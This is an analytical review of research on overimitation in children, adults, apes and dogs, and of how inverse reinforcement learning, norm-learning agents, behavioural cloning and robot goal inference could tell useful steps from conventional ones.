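Memory may also affect which steps children drop. In an experiment that Speidel and colleagues describe, children who had to wait before their turn forgot some of the routine, more often the useless step than the useful one. In another, three- and four-year-olds watched an adult touch pictures on a screen in a set order, tapping one twice for no reason. They were more likely to copy both the order and the extra tap when there were two pictures than when there were three. A young child who opens a box efficiently may therefore have remembered only the steps that worked.

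Memory is a less likely explanation for older children, since the increase with age that Marsh and colleagues found was limited to live demonstrations.

Adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, even though adults can easily remember a few steps and know how bolts and doors work. To find out why, McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 84 adults two demonstrations of how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. When both demonstrations included five useless actions, the adults copied an average of 3.7. When one demonstration left them out, the average fell to 1.0.

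Unlike the preschoolers in Nielsen and Blank's experiment, the adults did not copy whichever demonstrator stayed in the room. After seeing both methods, they averaged 0.9 useless actions in front of the woman who had performed them and 0.8 in front of the woman who had not. Adults who had seen only the long routine averaged 2.8 useless actions when left alone and about 4 when somebody was there. That difference was not significant, but with 12 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

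McGuigan and colleagues argue that adults conform to the majority, but the adults may just have copied the method they had seen most often. When 31 more people saw the long routine three times and the short one once, copying rose again. It rose to similar levels whether three women had each performed the long routine once (3.2 actions) or one woman had performed it three times (2.4), and in the second case there was no majority of people to conform to.

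The experimenters then told the same 31 people that they needed another box for the next participant and asked them to check whether the reward was inside. The averages dropped to 0.5 and 0.1. The adults evidently knew which actions they could skip, so confusion about the box cannot explain why they had performed them minutes earlier.

McGuigan and colleagues attribute the drop to the adults' belief that the experiment was over. The zoo study makes this doubtful, because visitors there copied useless steps without knowing that there was an experiment. Two other differences seem more important. Unlike the zoo visitors, the adults in the laboratory had seen the short method and had just been asked for a result, so the purpose of opening the box was clear.

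### Children outside Western cities

Most children in these experiments grew up in Western cities. *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* (Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli, 2010) compared children in Brisbane with children aged 2 to 13 from Bushman communities in southern Africa. (These communities prefer the name "Bushman", though outsiders have used it as an insult.) The two groups copied useless steps about equally. *Where Culture Takes Hold*, by Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues, later found little difference between 64 urban Australian children, 64 Bushman children and a group of Aboriginal Australian children, all aged 3 to 6.

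Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that the Bushman and Aboriginal communities had lived alongside Western society for generations. They instead studied the Aka of the Central African Republic, hunter-gatherers who move camp several times a year, and their neighbours the Ngandu, who farm and send their children to school. They tested 28 Aka children, 29 Ngandu children and 14 Aka adults. About a third of each group saw no demonstration. The others watched a man from their own community get bubble gum out of a clear box, using four useless steps and two useful ones.

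The table shows the share of successful participants who left out every useless step. The British figures come from earlier studies, which classified children by the approach they mainly used.

| Group | Left out the useless steps |
|---|---|
| Aka children, aged 4 to 7 | 60% |
| Ngandu children, aged 4 to 7 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 11% |
| British children, aged 3 to 5 | 0% |
| British toddlers, about 2½ years old | 50% |
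| British toddlers, just under 2 | 67% |

The difference between the Aka and Ngandu children is large, but the samples were small. The 60 per cent is 9 of 15 children, and the 15 per cent is 2 of 13. Another four Aka and seven Ngandu children saw the demonstration but never got the gum. The two groups did not differ reliably in a simple count of useless steps.

Berl and Hewlett suggest that Aka children feel free to do things their own way because the Aka value equality and personal autonomy, whereas the Ngandu teach respect for elders. Status also seems to matter. During preparations, the researchers originally trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate for the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. It would be useful to know whether the children willing to watch him would have copied more.

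The Aka adults don't fit this explanation, because they live by the same values as the children and almost all of them copied. Perhaps Aka children start copying later than British children do, but with only ten adults, any account of the change is speculative.

The researchers also consider whether Aka children may copy less because they have learned to expect fewer hidden mechanisms, rather than because of their attitude to elders. Aka children mostly handle objects whose workings they can see. Western children grow up with toys whose buttons have no visible connection to what they do, so they have more reason to suspect that tapping a clear box does something. All the studies of foragers used puzzle boxes, as *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* notes, so they don't show whether Aka children would also leave out the pointless parts of a greeting or a dance.

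Other comparisons have found the same influences in quite different places. In 2019 Stengelin and colleagues tested 125 children aged three to eight from two rural Namibian populations and a German city. *Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2024) reports that children in both countries copied more when the demonstrator was watching them. This suggests a social motive, but not necessarily a wish for company, because how much the children copied was unrelated to how readily they tried to re-engage the adult in a separate task. In another experiment that Mackie and colleagues cite, children copied less when the demonstrator turned away, but not when she left the room. This is puzzling, because a child who copies only to please an onlooker should have copied less in both cases.

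Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, tested 208 children aged 5 to 12 in a French city and in rural Serbia. The children had to hook a small bucket out of a jar. Of those who failed, 80 then watched an adult put a string round the jar before bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook. French and Serbian children copied the string about as often (12 of 43 and 10 of 37), but boys copied it much more often than girls, at 17 of 38 (45 per cent) compared with 5 of 42 (12 per cent).

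The researchers had not predicted this, and the earlier studies they reviewed had found no clear sex difference. They suggest that boys explore potential tools more. But a general tendency to handle objects can't explain the result, because only 1 of the 61 children who saw the adult make the hook without using the string touched it. If the difference is real, the demonstration must have made the string more interesting to boys or made them feel more obliged to follow the routine. A single unexpected result is not enough to tell which, and it needs to be replicated first.

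### When copying costs a toy

Copying a tap takes a child a second or two. In *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022) tried to give children a stronger reason not to copy. They recruited 108 children and analysed the results of 87, of whom 48 were Australian and 39 Bushman, aged three to six. The apparatus had two boxes with a sliding rod between them. Sliding the rod over one lid locked that box and freed the other. An adult demonstrated this, then put two toys in the box she had locked and one in the box she had opened. A child who copied her exactly would get one toy instead of the two available by sliding the rod the other way.

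For some children, the adult also tapped a wooden cube three times on a lid before using it to push the rod. These children averaged nearly three taps a turn, with little difference between Australians and Bushmen. Over two turns they collected an average of 2.2 toys out of a possible four, which was not reliably different from the 1.6 collected by children who had seen no demonstration. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that copying may hinder children less than people assume.

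That depends on the comparison. Children who saw no demonstration had to work out the rod themselves, and some got nothing. Those who had seen it move could have used that knowledge to get all four toys, and even by opening a box at random each time they would have averaged three. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that children may have missed the larger reward by concentrating on what the adult did.

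The experiment also provides little evidence about useless steps, because the taps didn't lose children any toys. Children lost toys by sliding the rod the way the adult had, which was a useful step. Comparing children who saw the taps with those who saw only the rod would help, but the published average for those who saw only the rod must be wrong, because at 2.22 toys it is higher than the averages for both the Australians (1.88) and the Bushmen (2.08) in that group.

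Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Do children imitate even when it is costly?*, gave 97 children aged four to six a task with marshmallows and craft sticks. The goal was either to collect marshmallows, a reward the children could eat, or to build a tower. The children copied the demonstrated actions closely whichever goal they had. This finding fits poorly with the experiments by Keupp and colleagues, in which children dropped a useless step when the adult asked for a result.

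### Apes and dogs

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees left out useless steps once they could see inside the box. Hoehl and colleagues report that the few later studies of apes, including Clay and Tennie's study of bonobos, had similar results. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, find no evidence so far that apes copy steps they can see are useless.

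Apes sometimes copy an odd action that works. In 2007 Buttelmann and three colleagues gave human-raised chimpanzees a task like the lamp experiment, and the chimpanzees copied an unusual action more when nothing had forced the demonstrator to use it. They can therefore reproduce what a person does, so their efficiency with puzzle boxes cannot be explained only by an inability to imitate. But chimpanzees raised by humans may differ from others. Sauciuc and Persson point out that apes who grew up with more experience of people are better at understanding a pointing finger. An ape that ignores a human's useless step may also have little interest in human habits, and might respond differently to another ape's.

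*Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes a version of the lamp experiment with dogs. In 2007 Range and colleagues had a trained dog pull a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. Dogs who watched her tended to copy the paw action if her mouth was free, but to use their mouths if she had been carrying a ball in hers. Huber takes this as evidence that dogs, like infants, draw conclusions about efficiency, though perhaps only from what they can see and without attributing thoughts to the demonstrator.

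In 2011, however, Kaminski and colleagues followed up the experiment and failed to reproduce its result. Huber does not mention this when discussing the experiment. The original experiment also has the same weakness as the one with the blanket. A ball in the demonstrator's mouth gives her a reason to use her paw, but it can also distract the dog watching her.

There is more evidence that dogs copy useless actions. In one earlier experiment, about half of the dogs touched coloured dots on a wall after seeing their caregivers do so, although the food was elsewhere. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, asked whether dogs do this because they misunderstand the task. In the demonstration, the caregiver crouched on all fours, stepped into an open box, nosed the lid off a bucket to reveal a ball, and stepped into the box again. Of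 the 81 dogs, 25 practised both actions before watching the demonstration and 28 watched it without practice. The remaining 28 had neither.

Mackie and Huber report that practice affected when dogs copied but not how often they did. But their overall count includes dogs that only walked up to the box and looked at it. Counting only trials in which a dog touched the box or stepped in gives a different result.

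| Dogs | Before getting the ball | After getting the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and demonstration | 19 of 100 trials | 13 of 100 trials |
| Demonstration only | 45 of 112 trials | 4 of 112 trials |
| Neither | 16 of 112 trials | 0 of 112 trials |

Before getting the ball, practised dogs used the box hardly more than dogs that had seen no demonstration. Many of the unpractised dogs may therefore have thought that the box helped. Mackie and Huber argue that the practised dogs, who knew the box was unnecessary, went back to it afterwards for a social reason. This is plausible, since a dog that already has the ball doesn't need the box. But a dog that goes straight to the bucket also has more of its one-minute turn left to wander about. The caregiver and the experimenter had also encouraged the dogs to step into the boxes during practice, so the dogs may have returned to the box because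 people had recently seemed to want them there, rather than because they were copying.

Mackie and colleagues tested 63 other dogs with the coloured dots to see whether they were trying to please somebody. The dogs touched the dots about as often when the caregiver faced the wall as when the caregiver watched. Dogs obey commands better when people are watching, so these dogs probably noticed whether the caregiver was watching. Unlike the children in Namibia and Germany, they do not seem to treat the dots as a command.

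### Why efficiency does not rank learners

It is tempting to arrange these results on a scale, with the sensible chimpanzee and the Aka child at one end and the gullible British adult at the other. A simple model of the choice shows what is wrong with that. Suppose a learner copies a step whenever

p × L + S > c

A learner copies a step when pL + S is greater than c, where p is the probability the learner gives to the step being necessary, L is the loss from failure, S is the value of doing the step for social reasons, such as following a rule or being like the demonstrator, and c is the effort. With invented numbers, let the effort be 1 and the loss from failure 4. A learner who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the step matters, and who has no social reason to do it, gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and leaves it out. Another learner understands the box better and puts the chance at only 5 per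 cent, but values doing things properly at 1, and so gets 0.05 × 4 + 1 = 1.2 and copies the step.

The adults McGuigan and colleagues tested are an example of why the count is misleading. Their reason for opening the box changed between the first box and the second.

To test whether learners leave out steps because they understand the mechanism, an experimenter has to vary how much of it they can see and keep the social situation the same. Horner and Whiten did this with opaque and clear boxes, but Berl and Hewlett used only a clear one. If Aka children copied the unnecessary steps on an opaque box, leaving them out on the clear one would reflect a judgement about the mechanism. If they also left them out on the opaque box, where they couldn't see that the steps were useless, a lack of interest in the demonstrator's way of doing things would be the better explanation.

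## What a learner that infers values can conclude from a useless step

Someone who skips a useless step may understand how the box works, or may just not care how other people open it. A machine that watches someone perform the step has to work out whether the person wants to do it or wrongly thinks it helps. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind a demonstrator's behaviour, and its mathematics shows which demonstrations could distinguish these two explanations.

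Suppose a man shows a machine how to get a toy out of a box, and taps the lid first in nine demonstrations out of ten. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers both use the choice rule from the lamp calculation, which makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. When the only options are to tap or not to tap, it gives

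log-odds of tapping = value of the tap itself + (believed gain in success × value of the toy) − effort

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that he taps divided by the chance that he does not. If he taps nine times in ten, the log-odds are ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If the effort is 1, the first two terms must add up to 3.2. These numbers and those derived from them are invented.

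### Two men who tap equally often

One man might value tapping at 3.2, because he enjoys it or thinks it proper, even though he knows it does nothing. Another might care nothing for tapping but believe that it adds 0.32 to his chance of getting a toy worth 10. A third might value tapping at 1.6 and believe that it adds 0.16 to his chance of getting the same toy. All three would tap 90 per cent of the time.

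More demonstrations let the machine estimate the log-odds more precisely, but they don't show how to divide that sum between its two terms. After ten demonstrations, the log-odds could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.1 and 4.3. After a thousand with the same share of taps, the range shrinks to between 2.0 and 2.4. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains more generally that no amount of data separates two reward functions that produce the same behaviour under this rule. It adds that the ambiguity is often harmless, because the same action may be best under every plausible reward function. Here the ambiguity matters, because a machine that has learned the tap is useless should leave it out when working for the man who is mistaken, and perhaps keep it for the man who values it.

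*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguities that a new environment can remove from those that nothing can. Rescaling creates an ambiguity that nothing can remove. If we double every value and also double the randomness in the man's choices, his behaviour stays the same, so "3.2" has meaning only relative to the effort and the randomness. But a new box can help us tell the two men apart.

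Suppose the lid on the new box is visibly disconnected from everything else, so tapping plainly cannot work. The man who values the tap still has log-odds of 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 and taps 90 per cent of the time. The man who thought it helped now expects no gain, so his log-odds are −1 and he taps 27 per cent of the time. A single tap on this box therefore multiplies the odds that the man values tapping, rather than having thought it helped, by 3.3. Three taps in a row multiply those odds by about 37, and one omission divides them by about seven.

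In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the machine choose the environment for each demonstration. It first tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where they are likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still unclear. In their experiments, this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. A machine choosing this way should request a demonstration on an unfamiliar box before another on the familiar one.

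Their guarantees, however, assume that the demonstrator knows how each environment works, even if he behaves imperfectly. Most inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption, which rules out from the start that the man is mistaken. If the tap does nothing and the man supposedly knows it, his believed gain must be zero, and the machine attributes the whole 3.2 to a love of tapping. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how machines learn from people's travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints in this way when the model leaves them out.

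In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to separate a person's beliefs from their rewards. Their method first uses the person's actions in tasks with known rewards to infer what the person believes each action does. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task. In a simulated grid world, a standard method learned the wrong rewards from a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs, but learned accurate ones when given those beliefs. In a spacecraft-landing game played by 12 people, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

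The program needs several known tasks. With only one, it could explain anything the person did by assuming he thinks every action leads straight to the goal. The rewards specified for those tasks must also be correct. If the programmer assumes that nobody values tapping a lid, the program will conclude that the man is mistaken, just as surely as the usual assumption leads it to conclude that he loves tapping.

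### A man who taps for an audience

The man might also value the tap at 3.2 only when somebody is watching. The original demonstrations are consistent with this, because somebody was watching all of them. The table shows how often each man would tap in other situations.

| Situation | Values the tap | Thinks it helps | Values it when watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original box, watched | 90% | 90% | 90% |
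| Tap plainly disconnected, watched | 90% | 27% | 90% |
| Toy already out, watched | 90% | 27% | 90% |
| Original box, alone | 90% | 90% | 27% |
| Effort raised from 1 to 3, watched | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Someone else skips the tap and gets the toy | Objects if he thinks everyone should tap | Is surprised | Has little reason to object |

Psychologists have already made most of these observations with children to find out why a child taps. They put a gap between the two halves of an igloo, performed useless steps after the toy was out, left the room, and had a puppet take the shortcut. A machine could use the same tests on the people it learns from.

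The learner would have to run some of the tests separately. If the man stops tapping when he works alone on a disconnected box, he may have been mistaken or may have wanted an audience, because his rate of tapping drops to 27 per cent under either explanation. Leaving him alone with the original box, and separately watching him with the disconnected one, would distinguish all three explanations.

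Making the tap more tiring does not separate the possible reasons for it, since the added effort lowers the log-odds of tapping by the same amount under each. It can still show whether the man is weighing effort against benefit, because someone who taps out of unthinking habit might go on tapping 90 per cent of the time however tiring it became. The effect of added effort also shows how much the step matters to him in total, and a machine learning from him needs that estimate if tapping might damage the toy. Children copied a useless step less when it destroyed something valuable, so their tendency to copy it, whatever the reason, was limited.

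The disconnected box is less decisive than the table suggests, because a convention may cover only one kind of box. A man who doesn't tap a different-looking box may think the rule doesn't apply to it. It would be better to keep the same box and change what he knows, by removing a panel so he can see that the lid touches nothing. If he then stops tapping, he most likely tapped because of a mistaken belief.

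A learner can also go wrong by pooling demonstrations from several people. If half of them value the tap itself and half think it helps, the group will tap about 58 per cent of the time on the disconnected box. A machine that assumes they are all alike will infer that each person values the tap at about 1.3 and thinks it adds 0.19 to the chance of success, which is true of nobody in the group. The child experiments carry the same risk because they mostly report group averages.

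The machine can learn something from protest that it cannot learn from the man's own tapping, because the formula covers only what he does himself. Tapping can be worth 3.2 to him whether it is a private taste or a rule for everyone, but only a rule gives him a reason to correct somebody else. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and defines normative behaviour by the pattern of approval and disapproval that a group conventionally attaches to it.

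But people may also object to things just because they are unfamiliar. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that humans and other animals like what they are used to and dislike surprises, so an observer with no rule in mind may still be unfriendly to someone who acts oddly. This could explain some of the children's protests against the puppet. It does not easily explain why they protested more when the adult had called the activity "daxing" than when she had called it ringing the bells, since the shortcut should have been about equally familiar in both cases.

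People who tap only for an audience may still be following a rule. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who comply with a norm as an end in itself from those who comply for some other reason, such as fear of punishment, and suggests measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. Most people probably have both kinds of motive. A man who taps 90 per cent of the time in company and 60 per cent of the time alone has log-odds of 2.2 and 0.4. If he knows the tap does nothing, he values it at about 1.4 for itself and another 1.8 for being seen doing it.

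### Dismissing the tap or rewarding it

A programmer could avoid all this by telling the machine to treat useless steps as noise. That is reasonable after one demonstration, since under the formula a man who gets nothing out of tapping would still tap 27 per cent of the time, but it is not reasonable after he has tapped nine times in ten. However random his choices, he would not take a tiring and worthless step more than 50 per cent of the time, and even at that rate he would tap nine or more times in only about one of every 93 sets of ten. A machine that ignores every step with no physical effect will open boxes quickly but break the customs of the people it works for.

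Assigning reward to every step the man performs causes the opposite problem, because the machine then treats his mistake as one of his values. It taps disconnected boxes, which he would mostly leave alone. If somebody shows him that the tap does nothing, he will stop, but the machine will keep tapping on his behalf.

As a middle course, the machine can weigh the risk of tapping needlessly against the risk of leaving out a tap the man values. Suppose the downside of tapping is 1 unit and the benefit to a man who values it is 3.2 units. Tapping is then worthwhile on average if the probability that he values it is above about 31 per cent. This assumes that he wants the machine to tap. He probably does if he is following a convention that applies to anyone who opens the box. If he just likes making the sound, he may prefer to tap the lid himself.

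### Rules with no direct benefit

A useless step is more likely to be a convention if people have many arbitrary conventions. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that every society probably does. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with most dress codes. They chose the word "silly" to be provocative, and they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

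Their main example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm unless they are in storage. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

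A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might work out which steps make an arrow fly and drop the rest. Its arrows would then work but offend the Awá. The clearest evidence that they would take offence is how they treat the one man who makes his arrows differently. His arrows are 2.3 metres long, when the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7, and he decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that watched only the making of arrows would not see how the others respond to him.

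Hadfield-Menell and his co-workers argue that groups keep silly rules, which help nobody directly, because people need to know whether others will enforce the important rules, and silly rules let them find out when little is at stake.

The test used simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent was a possible victim and another a bystander, and an outsider broke a rule unless the bystander was a punisher. With an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. With a silly rule, the victim neither gained nor lost, but still learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lost a small amount by signaling that they would punish. Any agent could leave the group for good and receive nothing more, so staying was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers.

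In the simulations, 60 per cent of group members were willing to punish rule-breakers. When the agents were already confident of this, silly rules only reduced their payoffs, and groups with many of them shrank. When the agents were unsure, their average estimate was still 60 per cent, but it rested on so little evidence that seeing one bystander fail to punish would lower it to 40 per cent. An agent could therefore leave a good group after some early bad luck. Silly rules gave it more bystanders to observe between important interactions. When nine interactions in ten involved silly rules and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 rounds, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

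When only 40 per cent of the agents were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. This was also an advantage, because the agents now stood to lose by staying in the group and they found that out sooner.

The simulation offers a reason why arbitrary rules might persist. It doesn't show that any particular odd step is such a rule, but it does give a learner a reason not to start by thinking conventions very unlikely. If the learner initially thinks the probability that the man values the tap is 0.02, three taps on a disconnected box would raise it to 0.43, whereas an initial probability of 0.3 would rise to 0.94.

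Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe two errors a machine could make after correctly recognising a step as a rule. It might predict that silly rules will be as stable from place to place as important ones, although a dress code can differ for no reason. Or it might treat all enforced rules as equally important, which works until following every rule takes too much time or effort. A machine short of time in a kitchen should skip the ceremonial tap on the jar before it skips washing the chicken knife, but it can't make that choice if it classes both only as things people get told off for omitting.

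### A taboo on harmless berries

The agents in that model already knew how to punish. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that had to learn everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and ate berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and from then on each berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had poisoned it.

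Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever hit that agent with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In other populations, a second, harmless berry was also taboo. A third set of populations had no taboos.

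Agents without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with only the useful taboo first learned to punish offenders and then learned to obey the taboo themselves. Agents with a second taboo spent less time poisoned throughout training, even though that taboo didn't protect them from anything. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing, and that this skill carried over to enforcing the useful one. The extra taboo may also have made their punishment more reliable. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to shooting innocent agents, while those with both taboos did not.

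The extra rule improved the group's total score only in the middle of training. Each correct punishment still lowered that score by a net 20 points, and the useless taboo led to punishments that protected nobody. The advantage tended to be larger with more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it did not rise steadily with either.

An observer who tried to infer these agents' values from what they ate would easily mistake their avoidance of a harmless berry for dislike, when they had learned to avoid it because eating it got them shot. They resemble the man who taps for an audience, and would presumably start eating the berry again if nobody punished them, although the researchers did not test this. The observer also could not tell from their avoidance which of the two berries was poisonous, and the agents themselves did not need to know.

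The same uncertainty affects which steps count as useless. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American communities that add a handful of ash when they cook maize. People there generally say it is their tradition and cannot give another reason, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A machine with information about boiling maize but not about niacin would classify adding the ash as a silly rule. In the formula's terms, the believed gain can be real even when neither the demonstrator nor the learner can explain it.

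### Learning rules that nobody announces

In the berry experiment, the researchers set the agents' rules and marked offenders by changing their colour. Later researchers have tried to do without these aids. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents see every punishment in the group. Each agent used these to learn to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. Shared norms emerged without anyone specifying them in advance.

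Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, removed punishment. Their learner assumes that everybody follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests, so when several agents do something that doesn't benefit them, it treats this as evidence of a rule. It would reason the same way if it saw a whole village tap its boxes. The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps as they gathered apples, cleaned a river and paid one another, and it chose among 68 possible rules.

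When the agents were following five of these rules, the learner confidently identified 83 per cent of them on average, but the agents followed only 32 per cent of the rules it was confident about. For example, it decided that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody had had the chance to break this supposed rule. The learner also tended to miss the real rule that farmers must pay the cleaner, because the farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. Protests from the agents might have corrected both errors, since they would object to a missed payment but not to someone walking beside a dirty river.

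When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established rules, the learners converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Each learner tended to avoid breaking any rule it believed in, so one learner's mistaken guess that a rule existed could become a custom for all three. This suggests that a useless step can become a convention because observers assume it already is one.

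In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that language models joining a group copied its members' personal quirks along with the rule the group enforced, even when copying the quirks put them at a disadvantage.

### Choosing whom to copy

A learner could find a demonstrator who wants the same things and copy all of that person's actions, without working out the reason for each step. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested whether people do this. They had 150 British adults play an online game in which they walked across a grid to collect one coloured gem per level. Each colour was worth a certain number of points, which earned real money. Before each turn, participants watched computer-controlled agents choose gems. One agent had the same point values as the participant and another had different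 ones.

In one condition, 72 participants first saw both agents choose among gems whose values the participants knew. They then had to play two levels without seeing where the gems were, and in both levels 63 of the 72 followed the agent who shared their values. When the gems were new and participants had not been told their values, 50 and then 55 of the 72 still followed that agent.

The other 78 participants had to make a harder inference. After seeing the original two agents, they watched two newcomers, one of whom chose the same gems as the agent who shared the participants' values. They then chose between gems of unknown value with only the newcomers to guide them. In the first such level, 52 of the 78 followed the newcomer who had chosen like that agent. In the second, 41 did, which is about what guessing would produce. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some people used the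 last level to find out what the other gem was worth. But only 16 of the 78 mentioned anything like the intended reasoning when asked to explain their choices, so the evidence for this longer chain of inference is fairly weak.

The experiment shows that adults can use what somebody wants to decide whether to follow him. But the agents always took the best route to the gem they wanted, so the experiment does not show that this would protect adults from copying useless steps. The man who wrongly thinks that tapping opens the box wants the toy as much as anybody does, and someone who copied him because they shared his goal would copy the mistake too. Sharing a demonstrator's values is therefore a good reason to follow him only if his beliefs are also sound.

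### Are children a good standard?

The experiments measured what children do, and children can be wrong, so a machine built to copy what children copy could repeat their mistakes. Some children who copied a useless step may have misjudged the mechanism. Others may have seen a rule where the adult had none, as Keupp and her colleagues suspect young children often do. Even if children's habits serve them well on the whole, a machine that knows more about boxes and less about people will make different mistakes and need different habits.

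A child's copying also doesn't necessarily show what she thinks the adult values, because the formula applies to her too, with her own values and beliefs in it. She may think the adult tapped by mistake but tap anyway because she wants to be like him. Or she may understand that he cares about tapping but skip it because she doesn't. To find out what she has inferred about him, an experimenter would have to ask her to predict what he will do when alone, or to get the box ready for him the way he would like it.

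The child's answer is also awkward to judge. The adult in a puzzle-box experiment usually taps because the experimenters have told him to and a child is watching. He doesn't think the tap helps, belongs to no group that taps boxes, and would presumably go straight for the toy if he were alone. Of the three men in the table, he most resembles the one who taps for an audience. A child who concludes that this is how people open such boxes is wrong, though her inference is sensible given what she saw.

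## Robots and language models that must choose which steps to copy

In behavioural cloning, a machine learns only to match the demonstrator's recorded actions, without inferring what the demonstrator values. It therefore has no basis for treating a tap on a jar lid differently from the twist that opens it. If the demonstrator taps the lid nine times in ten, the machine will tap it about as often.

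### A driver that never starts to brake

Cloning can also produce a mistake that looks unlike any in the puzzle-box experiments. Suppose a camera in a car films both the road and a dashboard light that shows when the driver is braking. In every 200 frames he brakes once, for 20 frames, and the light comes on and goes off one frame late. A machine that brakes whenever the light is on will differ from him in only two of the 200 frames, a 99 per cent match. A machine that brakes for pedestrians may match him less often, because it will sometimes start braking earlier or later than he does. Training therefore favours the machine that relies on the light. When that machine drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

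Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this kind of error in 2019 and called it causal confusion. The cloned driver fails to brake when it should because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the reason to brake. Overimitation is a different error, since a child who taps a transparent box is copying something the demonstrator really did, and she still gets the toy.

To correct the cloned driver, the engineer has to break the link between the light and the braking, for instance by covering the light. More recordings of the same kind would not help, just as watching the same puzzle-box routine again doesn't show a child which steps she could skip.

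### Moved on purpose or moved out of the way

Some robot systems are designed to infer why a person made each movement. In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) considered a cook who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the crackers put away, or the box may have been blocking the bowl. A robot that copies her goal should put the crackers away only in the first case. An infant faces a similar problem when watching a woman do something with her head while her hands are occupied.

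Their program tracks the objects in a video and divides it into segments in which one object moves. If a movement both put the box in storage and cleared a path for the bowl, the program compares the two explanations:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−(cost of path taken + least cost of finishing)) / exp(−least cost from the start)

An explanation is less plausible if the cook did more than it required. In the difficult case, where the box ends up both in storage and out of the way, neither explanation leaves anything to finish. The movement already made is also the same under both, so the comparison depends only on which outcome required more movement from the start.

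Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the box 10 centimetres takes 1 unit of effort, and that the box clears the path after 20 centimetres and reaches the storage area after 50. Putting the crackers away is then exp(5 − 2), or about 20, times better as an explanation than clearing the path, because a cook who only wanted to clear the path could have stopped sooner. If the box reached the storage area after 10 centimetres and cleared the path only after 40, clearing the path would be about 20 times better.

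Huang and colleagues tested the program on videos of people cooking soup or tinned meat in a mock kitchen. They collected 96 videos, four for each of 24 tasks, and left out those in which the tracker lost the objects too often. In every task, an object blocked one of the steps, but moving that object to a particular place was part of the goal in only some tasks. The program recovered the exact goal 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the best earlier method they tried. Removing the "out of the way" explanation reduced the program's score to 29 per cent. A method that treated everything true at the end of the video as intended never recovered the exact goal.

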